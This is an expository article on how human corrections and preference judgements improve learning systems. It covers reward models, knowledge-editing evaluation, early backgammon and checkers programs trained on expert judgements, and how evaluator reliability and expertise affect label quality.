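# When human corrections improve learning systems: evaluator expertise and representational capacity

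## What a correction is, and how to tell whether it helped

Many computer systems change their behaviour because a person signalled that an output should have been different. The person may mark an answer wrong, pick the better of two answers, give a score from 1 to 5, name the fault or write out a fix. Each of these is a correction. The person who gives it is the evaluator, and the system, or the part of it that changes, is the learner.

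*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "corrections" more narrowly, as one of ten feedback types alongside comparisons, critique, scores and natural language. The wider sense suits the question of why some of these signals improve behaviour on many later cases that nobody looked at, while others fix a single answer, fix nothing, or make the system worse.

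### A reply about a refund

Suppose a travel company uses a language model, a program that generates text, to draft replies to customers. A guest writes that the host has cancelled the booking and asks for a refund. The draft offers half the money back, which is the rule for guests who cancel their own bookings. An employee who reviews drafts and knows the rule marks a second draft, which offers a full refund, as better. The employee is the evaluator, the model is the learner, and marking the second draft as better is the correction.

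In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 customer-support agents at Airbnb compare pairs of suggested replies during their ordinary work. The agents also noted whether they used one of the replies and why, rated the documents it was based on, and flagged missing documents. They covered more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, and Airbnb then retrained its models on the results.

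Several things have to happen before a click helps a later customer. The evaluator first has to notice the difference between the drafts, which a new employee who has never read the cancellation rules will not do. The judgment then has to be recorded, and most forms of record lose something. "The second is better" leaves out the reason. It also shows only that the evaluator preferred the full-refund draft to the other one, and a better reply may exist that nobody drafted. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) similarly treats a person's intervention to correct a robot as evidence of what the person prefers, not as a demonstration of the best possible behaviour.

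Next, the learner has to connect the judgement to features, which are properties it can use to tell cases apart, such as who cancelled or how long the reply was. The system then has to store the change in the model's internal weights, a written rule or a memory of past conversations. The stored change also has to affect behaviour when a relevant case arrives, which does not always happen. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents equipped with Mem0, a memory system that stores past corrections and retrieves them for new tasks. The agents still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences.

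### How one comparison reaches other cases

In the most common arrangement for language models, the click changes the drafting model indirectly, through a reward model that stands in for the evaluator. Given a request and a reply, the reward model returns one number, a prediction of how people would rate the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe. Developers train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model.

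Since evaluators supply comparisons and the reward model has to produce scores, something must link the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every reply has a hidden score r and that the chance of an evaluator preferring A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the full-refund reply has a score of 1.5 and the half-refund reply 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

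The score itself is, in the simplest version, a weighted sum of features. A reward model built on a language model takes its features from the model's internal state (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, by the count of Liu and colleagues), but three are enough to see how a correction travels. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 otherwise:

- the reply offers a full refund;
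- the reply offers a full refund and the host cancelled;
- the reply offers a full refund and the booking number is the one in the corrected case.

All weights start at zero, so the model gives each reply in a pair a probability of 0.5. Standard training changes each weight by the product of three numbers: the step size, the probability the model gave to the rejected reply, and the difference in that feature between the two replies. With a step size of 1, our reviewer's click raises all three weights to 0.5. In the corrected case, the preferred reply now scores 1.5 higher than the other, so its probability rises to 0.82. For other bookings that a host cancelled, two of the three features apply, and the full refund gets a probability of 0.73. But the first feature also applies when guests cancelled themselves, so the model now wrongly favours a full refund for them, at 0.62, which it did not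 do before the correction.

One click has therefore produced some memorising, some generalising and some damage. A contrasting comparison separates these effects. If an evaluator next prefers the half refund for a guest who cancelled, the same arithmetic lowers the figure for the full refund to 0.47 for other guests who cancelled and leaves it at 0.59 for host cancellations. The second comparison makes the first more useful, but only because the learner had a feature for who cancelled.

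### Three groups of cases and a control

Finding out whether a correction helped requires checking the corrected case, similar cases that nobody corrected, and unrelated cases that should stay the same. Researchers who study knowledge editing, which changes single facts inside a trained language model, have a name for success in each kind of case. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) defines reliability as giving the new answer to the edited question, generalizability as giving it to questions with the same meaning, and locality as keeping the old answers to unrelated questions.

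The comparison also needs a control, which is the same learner without the correction. A reusable improvement is a gain over that control on cases nobody corrected. The numbers below are invented and continue the refund example.

| Learner (invented figures) | Corrected case | 100 other host cancellations | 200 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no correction | wrong | 40 right | 180 right |
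| Correction memorised | right | 41 right | 180 right |
| Correction generalised | right | 78 right | 179 right |
| Correction did damage | right | 80 right | 142 right |

All three corrections would look successful if we checked only the corrected case. Checking other host cancellations as well would favor the last learner, even though it now offers full refunds to nearly everybody. Whether its gain outweighs its loss depends on how common host cancellations are. If they make up 5% of messages, a gain of 40 points on them raises overall accuracy by 2 points, while a loss of 19 points on all other messages lowers it by 18.

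The control, a system that received no corrections, is easy to leave out, but it changes how many results should be read. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents that had received no corrections still satisfied 31.6% of the preferences, by chance or through their default behavior, so the 42.5% that agents reached with Mem0 is a gain of about 11 points. On one benchmark that Pohl and colleagues used, the unedited version of GPT-J, an older open language model, scored 0.543 when they searched its generated answers for the expected words, and the best edited version scored 0.537. The unedited score is high partly because the benchmark, by design, includes questions that the unedited model gets right. Still, without that score for comparison, 0.537 could have been mistaken for a modest success.

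How the answers are scored also matters. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual scoring of edits with an evaluation closer to real use. On a set of factual questions that the edits were supposed to fix, an editing method called MEND had a reliability of 0.967 under the usual scoring but only 0.288 under the more realistic evaluation.

The choice of unrelated questions also matters. If a refund rule has spread too far, questions from guests who cancelled will reveal it, but questions about lost keys rarely will. *KLOD* (2026), a study of edits that leave other knowledge unchanged, measures the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that match the model's predictions before the edit, and separately reports an average over general tests such as school mathematics and translation. Matching the old predictions is a check for side effects, not for quality, since an old error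 that survives counts as a match.

### The test on real systems

Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) come close to running the whole test in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. Their system answers questions about a table of 159 cancer-trial records, including questions whose answers must be inferred from the table, such as which platinum drug a treatment contains. They supplied corrections on 299 questions and held out 1,201. The system used the corrections to write 24 small programs for deriving such answers. On the held-out questions, its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%.

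To check whether the system had only memorized the answers it was shown, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, accuracy for single values still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, which is good evidence that the system had learned rules.

The gains were very uneven, however. Of 31 families of questions, ten improved by more than a point, 20 hardly changed, and one got much worse. In that family, which had 17 questions about drugs that block blood-vessel growth, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring family, and F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%. If every question counts equally, that drop lowers the overall score by only about 1.3 points, so nobody could have detected it from the overall gain of 7 points. The corrections were also simulated from reference answers, so they contained no slips or misunderstandings. A real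 panel of clinicians would probably have produced a smaller gain.

The damage was milder in Airbnb's trial. When Zhao and colleagues trained the reply model on only the clearer preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the sources the model cited and those the human agents cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only comparisons in which the agent had also adopted the reply raised the overlap to 0.137, but helpfulness dropped to 0.718, losing most of its gain. Agents seem not to give citations much weight when judging which reply is better, but to have more reason to when they are about to send the reply.

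Zhou and colleagues tested their own method, which turns corrections into rules with a stated scope. Agents collected corrections on one set of tasks, then worked on new tasks with their stored rules frozen and no further help. On one benchmark with simulated users, agents running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol violated every preference without memory and 39.2% with the stored rules. Their task scores barely changed (77.8 without memory and 78.5 with the rules), so they followed more preferences without doing worse on the tasks.

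### Why a correction fails, and when more data helps

If the test shows no gain on similar cases, the problem may be poor judgements, too few judgements, or the learner itself. Each problem needs a different remedy, and collecting more data is the right one less often than people assume.

Evaluators make errors of judgement when they click the wrong button, get tired or read carelessly. If these errors are independent of one another, they are noise, and averaging reduces them. For example, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Evaluators also differ in reliability, so giving them equal votes is not always the best way to combine their judgements. Averaging does not remove a bias that reviewers share. If the company trained all its reviewers from an outdated handbook, a hundred of them will endorse the same wrong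 refund.

Researchers often judge the quality of evaluations by how often evaluators agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of replies at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two evaluators sort items into categories. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If reviewers with these approval rates agreed 90% of the time, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of evaluators and with missing judgements, and it can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores and gives the share of their variation that comes from differences between the rated items rather than from differences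 between evaluators or random error. All three measure consistency rather than correctness, so they can be high even when the reviewers all rely on the same outdated handbook.

Having too few judgements is the one failure that more data directly fixes. In the standard theory that Liu and colleagues set out, the error in the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many. But the comparisons have to be informative. Other things being equal, a comparison whose outcome the model predicts with 95% confidence provides about a fifth as much information as one it predicts with 50% confidence, so many more judgements of the same obvious mistake would help little.

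The last possibility is that the learner cannot express the distinction the evaluator is drawing. Suppose the drafting system receives the guest's message but not the booking record, and the messages do not mention who cancelled. Reviewers, who can see the record, prefer the full refund in the 70% of cases where the host cancelled and the half refund in the rest. Because the learner cannot tell these cases apart, the best it can do is settle on a probability of 0.7 and always offer the full refund, which will be wrong 30% of the time however many corrections it receives. The reviewers are neither noisy nor biased, but their judgements look like noise when the booking record is missing. Adding the record would fix the problem. In other systems the information is present but the learner's form cannot use it, so a different learner is needed.

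Roy Choudhury and colleagues had a family of this sort. Its 46 questions did not specify which of the table's endpoint fields they referred to, and the system's F1 was zero both before and after the corrections.

An easy way to tell these failures apart is to train on a quarter of the corrections, then half, then all of them, and measure the error on similar uncorrected cases each time. If the error is still falling when all the corrections are used, more judgements will probably help. If it has levelled off and the evaluators agree well with one another, the likelier explanations are a missing distinction and a bias the evaluators share. One can look for a missing distinction by asking what the evaluators knew that the learner did not receive. A shared bias shows up only when the judgements are compared with an outside standard, such as the text of the refund policy.

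## Two early game programs taught by experts

Board games make it easier to tell faulty judgements from distinctions a program cannot represent, because researchers can count a trained program's wins over several hundred games. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, researchers taught a checkers program and a series of backgammon networks from the moves and opinions of strong players. They varied both the form of the expert's judgement and what the program could represent, and published enough figures to compare the effects, though some of the comparisons are less well controlled than they appear.

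### A backgammon network that learned from scores

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move their pieces, called men, in opposite directions along a track of 24 locations. A player who lands on a lone enemy man "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more men on one location hold it as a "point", where the opponent cannot land. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Most programs and people therefore look only a turn or two ahead and rely on judging positions, which is the kind of knowledge an expert can pass on.

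*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) describes a network trained on such judgements. A separate program listed the legal moves, the network scored each one, and the system played the move with the highest score. The training data were 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll and its legal moves. Tesauro, a strong player, scored the few moves in each position that seemed worth a comment, from −100 (the worst possible) to +100 (the best possible). Unscored moves were more likely to be bad than good, so the training procedure usually skipped them and otherwise gave them a random target between −65 and +35.

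Many of the positions were corrections. According to the longer account, *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989), about 800 were ones the network had played badly in games, and Tesauro designed another 150 to correct particular mistakes. The rest came from textbooks and from games he played against himself.

The network received 459 numbers as input. Most described how many men stood at each location before and after the move. The others encoded eight features that a conventional program had computed in advance, such as the chance that the opponent would hit a lone man. "Hidden units" between the inputs and the final score allowed the effect of one input to depend on others. Tesauro and Sejnowski played the network against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength, and measured how often the network picked the expert's preferred move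 in 1,000 positions it had not trained on.

| Network | Agreement with the expert | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Best network (two layers of 24 hidden units) | 54.0% | 59% ± 3 |
| One layer of 24 hidden units | 54.2% | 57% ± 5 |
| One layer of 24, half the positions | 51.8% | 58% ± 5 |
| No hidden units | 48.5% | 50% ± 3 |
| No noise in training | 49.9% | 45% ± 3 |
| No pre-computed features | 48.8% | 41% ± 2 |

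Taking away the pre-computed features lowered the win rate by 18 percentage points, far more than the margins could explain. The effect of halving the data is less clear. The fair comparison is with the full-data network of the same design, which won 57% of its games, one point less than the network trained on half the positions. With margins of five points on each side, which would correspond to only about 100 games if they are standard errors, the results are too imprecise to show whether the extra positions helped. Agreement with the expert did fall by 2.4 points when the data was halved. Tesauro and Sejnowski had dropped positions at random, and they concluded that adding more examples would help little unless someone chose them carefully.

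The network without hidden units and the network without pre-computed features agreed with the expert almost equally often, but the first won 50% of its games and the second 41%. Tesauro and Sejnowski would have badly underrated the features if they had measured only agreement. Agreement counts every departure from the expert's move as the same error, whether the network's move is nearly as good or loses the game.

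One of their examples shows the effect of including an input for the risk of being hit. In a position just after the opponent's first move, a network without this input left two lone men directly exposed. That play would have been correct at the very start of the game, and the board had hardly changed since. A network with the input chose a different move, which Tesauro and Sejnowski considered by far the best and had not thought of themselves.

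### One input for two concepts

An earlier version of the network had an odd tendency to stack men on points it already held, especially on location 20, an important point near the end of White's journey. The cause was a single input for each location, which switched on whenever a move changed the number of men there and left at least two.

Making a new point on location 20 is very valuable, so the expert gave high scores to moves that did so. These moves all switched on the same input, and training gave it a large positive weight. But adding a third or fourth man to a point White already held also switched on that input, so this useless move received the same bonus. Other inputs detected the crowding and lowered the score, but not by enough to cancel the bonus. With a roll of 5 and 1, for example, most people would have moved men from location 4 to 9 and from 4 to 5. The network played the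 first half of that move and then put another man on location 20, which reduced its chances of making further points.

Tesauro and Sejnowski blamed the coding of the board rather than the expert's data. They gave the network separate inputs for making a point and for changing the number of men on an existing one. They report that the stacking stopped and the network played significantly better overall, but they give no separate win rate for the change.

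The bonus spread to the wrong moves much as the full refund spread to the wrong guests in the refund example. Unlike a drafting system without the booking record, however, the backgammon network had inputs for the number of men at each location both before and after the move. These were enough to distinguish making a point from adding to one, so a network with hidden units could in principle have learned the difference. But the shared input made the wrong generalisation much easier to learn than the right one. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989) warn that undoing such a false generalisation may take an excessive number of examples.

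They also found that a single correction could fail completely. In one position White was far behind and had to hit an enemy man to have any real chance of winning. The network scored the hit at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored a quiet move that made another point near home at 0.98. They added the quiet move to the training data with a large negative score, but the network did not learn the correction because many other examples gave moves of that type very high scores. The network learned to put hitting first in such positions only after they added about 20 hand-made examples of the same kind. Ordinary games would have supplied few of these, since a choice between a hit and a very good quiet move seldom arises.

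Part of the difficulty was that the network scored each move separately. The quiet move would usually have been right if no hit had been available, and the description of the move itself did not change when a hit was available. The network would have had to infer from the initial position that a better move existed.

### Learning from choices

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), Tesauro trained the network on the moves experts chose instead of on numerical scores. He argued that experts do not naturally think in scores and would take far too long to score every alternative. It is easier to let the expert play and record each choice. Each recorded choice implies that the chosen move was better than all the other legal ones.

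During training, the new network received the positions that two alternative moves would lead to and learned to pick the better one. An unrestricted network might rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or change its answer when the two positions were swapped. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended on the difference between the two numbers. This makes the ranking consistent and lets a network trained only on pairs score a single position, as today's reward models do.

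The data came from 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. He divided the positions into five classes, set aside 200 positions from each class for testing, and trained a specialist network for each. "Bearing in" means bringing men home for the final stage, and "bearing off" means removing them from the board.

| Class of position | Scoring network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
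| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others (the largest class) | 58% | 65% |

The figures are again the share of test positions in which the network picked the expert's move. Agreement improved in four classes and fell slightly in one. Each class had only 200 test positions, so the fall was four positions and the gain in the largest class was 14, and neither figure is very precise. Over all five test sets, agreement rose from 62% to 65.6%. Against Gammontool, the networks' share of wins rose from 59% over 500 games to 64% over 2,000. The comparison network for the largest class had only about 300 weights, while the scoring network had 8,000.

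Tesauro trained both kinds of network on the same records, which contained only the moves he had chosen and no hand-entered scores. The scoring network learned a separate target for each move, while the comparison network learned from the chosen move paired with the others. The table therefore compares two ways of using choices. The experiment did not test whether training on choices works better than training on scores.

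Several other things changed at the same time. The scoring networks had 651 inputs describing how a move altered the board, while the comparison networks had 289 describing only the resulting position. Training also drew much more from each record. For a typical position with about 20 legal moves, the comparison network received about 40 comparisons, whereas the scoring network received three or four moves. Training also no longer used random targets for moves without a comment. Tesauro suspected that this last change accounted for some of the improvement in the network's worst moves, which had become rarer, less severe and easier to explain.

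The random targets suggest why an expert's choice of move might be better used in pairwise comparisons. In the 1987 experiments, a network that never saw the unscored moves won only 45% of its games, so even random targets were better than leaving those moves out. A comparison replaces the random target with a judgment the expert actually made, that this move was worse than the one he played. But nobody ran the experiment that would settle the matter by changing only the form of the target while keeping the inputs and the number of presentations fixed.

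The nearest thing to evidence on how graded scores compare with bare choices comes from the two papers' results. The best 1987 network learned from 3,202 positions with hand-entered scores and won 59% of its games. The 1988 scoring networks learned from choices in about 8,000 positions and also won 59%. The networks and the positions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, recorded choices reached the same level with two and a half times as many positions, and the expert only had to play games instead of entering scores by hand.

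### Samuel's checkers program

Two decades before Tesauro, Samuel also treated an expert's recorded move as better than its alternatives. For *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he used about 250,000 board situations from published games between masters. Most of the games were draws, and where one side won, he used only the winner's moves. He acknowledged that the recorded move might not be the only good one, and might even be a mistake, but expected such cases to matter little if the recorded moves were usually right.

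Samuel's program described each position by about 27 properties, which he called parameters. One parameter was +1 if a player had complete control of his own back row and the opponent did not, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. Samuel compared two ways of combining the parameters into one score for the position.

The older way was a linear formula, a weighted sum of the parameters. To find the weights, or coefficients, the program went through the master games and compared the position after the recorded move with the positions after the other legal moves. For each parameter it counted how many of the alternatives had a lower value than the recorded move (L) and how many had a higher one (H). The coefficient was

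C = (L − H) / (L + H)

This is 1 if the recorded move always has the highest value of the parameter, −1 if it always has the lowest, and 0 if the parameter is unrelated to the masters' choices.

A linear formula adds the same amount for control of the back row whatever else is happening on the board. It cannot express that back-row control might matter a great deal to a player who also holds the centre and very little to one who does not. Samuel's newer method, developed from a proposal by the MIT graduate student Arnold Griffith, could express this by using "signature tables". A signature table has a separate cell for every combination of values of a few parameters. During learning, the program credited the cell that matched the recorded move and debited the cells that matched the rejected ones, so each combination acquired its own value.

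Samuel divided 27 parameters into nine groups of three because a single table for all of them would have been impossibly large. The three parameters in each group had 3, 5 and 7 permitted values, so each group needed a table of 105 cells. A single table would have needed 105 to the ninth power, or more than 10^18 cells. The outputs of the nine tables, rounded to five levels, were the inputs to three more tables, whose outputs went into a last table that produced the final score. This arrangement could represent any interaction within a group, but it could represent interactions between groups only coarsely.

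Samuel measured the result with the same type of coefficient, applied to the whole evaluation. L was now the number of alternative moves that the program rated below the masters' move, and H the number that it rated as high or higher. After 183,877 moves, the coefficient was 0.26 for the linear formula and 0.48 for the signature tables. This means that the linear formula rated 63% of the alternatives below the masters' move, and the tables rated 74% below it.

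The linear formula reached 0.26 after about 50,000 moves and stayed there, although the program went on to analyse more than three times as many. Over those later moves, the tables rose from 0.43 to 0.48, so the masters' games still contained usable information after the linear formula had stopped improving. A learner that cannot represent some relevant distinction would be expected to level off like this. Here, changing the learner's form brought an improvement that additional expert moves did not.

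The comparison is cleaner than those in backgammon because both methods used the same games and the same 27 parameters. But it probably overstates the weakness of linear formulas in general, because Samuel set each coefficient from that parameter's counts alone. If two parameters measured nearly the same thing, both received full weight and the formula counted the property twice. Adjusting all the coefficients together would have avoided this and might well have produced a result above 0.26. Tesauro trained his comparison networks this way. They had no hidden units, so each was also a linear formula, and he reported with some surprise that adding hidden units did not improve them.

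Every cell in a table needed examples, so larger tables learned more slowly, and some combinations never occurred in the master games. Samuel estimated the missing values from neighbouring cells, in some cases assuming that the effects were linear after all. Judged move by move, the tables were also the more erratic method early in learning, even though their coefficient was higher from the start.

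In a test on 895 moves, the program with signature tables rated the masters' move above all others in 38% of cases, and above all but one in another 26%. Samuel reasoned that a position often has two equally good moves and took the sum, 64%, as a fair estimate of how often the program would play acceptably without looking ahead.

Neither method could use a property that was missing from the list of parameters, which people had drawn up. Samuel acknowledged the list's weaknesses. He was not a very good player himself, and the experts he consulted, who included the best in the world, mostly could not put what they knew into words. Their recorded moves reflected that knowledge, but the program could learn from them only what the parameters could represent. In 1967 Samuel thought a program that could generate its own parameters was as far off as it had been in 1959.

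### A network without an expert

Tesauro later built Neurogammon, a network that learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself instead of studying expert games. After each move, the network estimated the likely result of the game, and training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one. At the end of the game, training used the actual result in place of a new estimate.

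The first versions of TD-Gammon received only the positions of the pieces, with no pre-computed features. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) reported that they surpassed comparable networks trained on a massive set of expert examples. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), the best of them was about equal to Neurogammon, which did have those features. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input, the self-taught network played far better than Neurogammon. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

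Learning from experts limits a program in a way that self-play does not. Tesauro and Sejnowski noted in 1989 that a student who learns only from a teacher cannot surpass the teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance. Tesauro later added that backgammon experts had come to regard as wrong some beliefs they had once held almost unanimously, a clear case of shared bias. Robertie thought that in a few cases TD-Gammon had found strategies better than those top players normally used.

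However, the best network without features played 200,000 games against itself, while the comparison networks of 1988 had learned from only 400. Self-play could supply that many games only because the rules of backgammon determine the winner without human judgment, whereas no rule determines whether a reply to a customer who wants a refund is good.

Better inputs improved play regardless of who taught the network. After 200,000 games, the network without hand-made features had developed weight patterns that roughly matched what a human designer might call useful features. It still played worse than the version given Neurogammon's hand-made features.

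## What an expert evaluator adds, and how unequal evaluators are combined

A backgammon program can learn without experts, but a company improving its drafting model has to rely on people's judgement, and some people judge better than others. The company must decide whom to ask, how many people to ask about each case, and what to do when they disagree.

Expertise can improve a judgement in three ways. An experienced reviewer may see a difference that a new one misses, for example that a draft applies the rule for guest cancellations to a booking the host cancelled. She may be free of a bias that other reviewers share, such as a preference for long, apologetic replies. Or she may be more consistent, giving the same verdict on Friday as on Monday. Extra votes make up for inconsistency, but not for a lack of knowledge or a shared bias.

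### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

In its basic form, the Bradley–Terry model gives every evaluator the same chance of picking the better reply. To let evaluators differ, we can give evaluator k a reliability β_k that multiplies the difference between the hidden scores:

P_k(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_k(r_A − r_B)))

An evaluator with a reliability of 0 guesses, and one with a negative reliability tends to pick the worse reply. When the better reply leads by 1 point, an evaluator with a reliability of 2.2 picks it 90% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.4 picks it 60% of the time. When it leads by 5.5 points, the less reliable evaluator also reaches 90%. Experts therefore help most when two replies are close in quality, since almost any evaluator can spot a glaring mistake.

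Slips of the hand need a different parameter, because someone who clicks the wrong button one time in ten will do so however obvious the better reply is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe an older model, Crowd-BT, that fits this case. It mixes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability p with its reverse:

q_k · p + (1 − q_k)(1 − p)

Here q_k is the chance that the evaluator reports the preference implied by the shared scores. If q_k is 0.9, the evaluator picks the better reply at most 90% of the time, however large the gap between the scores.

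Neither parameter can represent a bias shared by all evaluators, since both formulas assume that every evaluator responds to the same hidden scores. If they all like long replies, training will add a bonus for length to the scores, and every evaluator will look reliable.

### How many votes noise costs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray, gives an estimate of what noise costs. If n evaluators vote independently and each is right with a probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

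e^(−2n(p − 0.5)²)

Setting this bound to 5% and solving for n gives about 3 / (2(p − 0.5)²) votes. That is 3 / 0.32, or about 10 votes, for evaluators who are right 90% of the time, and 3 / 0.02, or 150 votes, for those who are right 60% of the time. The second group's margin over chance is a quarter as large, so it needs about sixteen times as many votes. The bound overestimates the number needed (an exact calculation gives 3 votes and about 65), but by either calculation one evaluator from the first group is worth many from the second.

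If each vote is right only 40% of the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority is right 35% of the time with three votes and only 21% of the time with 15. With 150 votes, the same bound puts the chance of a correct majority below 5%.

A panel can be in this position without anyone noticing, because accuracy figures are averages. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the cases, but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, which depend on a rule that most of them have not read. Their overall accuracy is 80%. A majority vote of five reviewers is right 86% of the time, but a majority vote of 150 is right only about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the others wrong. If the reviewers had been right 80% of the time on every case, 150 votes would have removed almost all the errors.

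### Expert and crowd labels on the same replies

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. In the single-author preprint *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset to measure how much the choice of evaluators matters.

On the full data, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert label" for half the items depends on the tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the experts and the crowd name opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all items. To avoid this problem, Jha looked at the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these items. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and in the remaining disagreements one group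 had called a tie.

Noise alone could produce reversals at about this rate, so these differences may not reflect expertise. Suppose both groups came from the same population, every evaluator independently picked the better reply 80% of the time, and nobody called a tie. Two evaluators would then both be right on 64% of items and both be wrong on 4%. Among the items where each group's pair agreed internally, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha's second dataset also suggests that two votes make an unreliable label, whoever casts them. It compares the researchers who built the MT-Bench benchmark with experts they recruited. Both groups were presumably competent, yet they picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

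When Jha ranked the six models by win rate, the expert and crowd labels gave the same order. Each win rate averages over about 3,500 comparisons, so reversals in a model's favour mostly cancel reversals against it. Switching between expert and crowd labels changed the win rates by less than 3 points. But the order stayed the same partly by luck, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates that at least one model would change rank in 28% of repetitions with six models, and in 86% with ten models spread over the same range.

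Stable rankings are also poor evidence that individual labels are safe to train on. Suppose models X and Y are compared 100 times, and both the experts and the crowd prefer X in 60 of the comparisons. The crowd may still have disagreed with the experts on twenty comparisons, favouring X in ten and Y in the other ten. If the crowd chose the longer reply in all twenty, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to reward length.

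Jha goes further and treats any use of individual labels as unsafe, but the claim about reward models is a conjecture, and Jha did not train any. It is probably too broad, because a reward model also averages over its examples, so reversals unrelated to the content of the replies will largely cancel. The harmful reversals are those that correlate with some feature of the reply, and a leaderboard cannot reveal them because it averages over models rather than features.

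Jha tested language models that grade replies in place of people. Three of them matched the crowd's majority judgment more often than the experts' majority judgment, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so how well such a grader "agrees with humans" depends partly on whether its developers hired crowd workers or experts.

### Training on each group's labels

A more direct way to measure what expertise adds is to train the same learner on each group's labels and compare the results on new cases. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, did this with 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators marked which aspects of the restaurant the reviewer judged, such as food or service, and whether the judgement was positive. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. The table gives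 F1 scores, in per cent, for a fine-tuned LLaMA model tested on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators.

| Source of the labels | Agreement within the group, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | one person only | 86.4 | 71.5 |

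On the easier task, who supplied the labels hardly mattered. On the harder one, the expert's labels led to scores 6 points higher than the crowd's, and nearly 13 points higher with another training method, MvP. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several, and a majority vote among three people does little to correct a mistake that most of them make.

The table also shows that agreement can be a poor measure of label quality. The language model's repeated answers agreed with one another far more than the students' did, but training on its labels produced a worse model here.

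But the expert had some advantages besides skill. This annotator, a doctoral student who had helped to curate the original dataset, reviewed existing labels, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. The labels for the test sentences came from people with similar experience who had refined the guidelines together. Some of the expert's lead may therefore come from familiarity with the test's conventions.

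### When disagreement is error

In some tasks an expert adds little except consistency. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who had not seen their labels then judged 120 of the comments, and matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. This is the pattern one would expect if the crowdworkers applied the same standard as the expert, but less consistently, in which case a majority vote can stand in for the expert. The six crowdworkers had passed a qualification test, so a majority of unscreened workers might have done worse.

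Some of the noise seems to have come from the question evaluators were asked. In an early pilot with one overall question, agreement was only 0.175 on a version of kappa for several evaluators. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. In the next pilot, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

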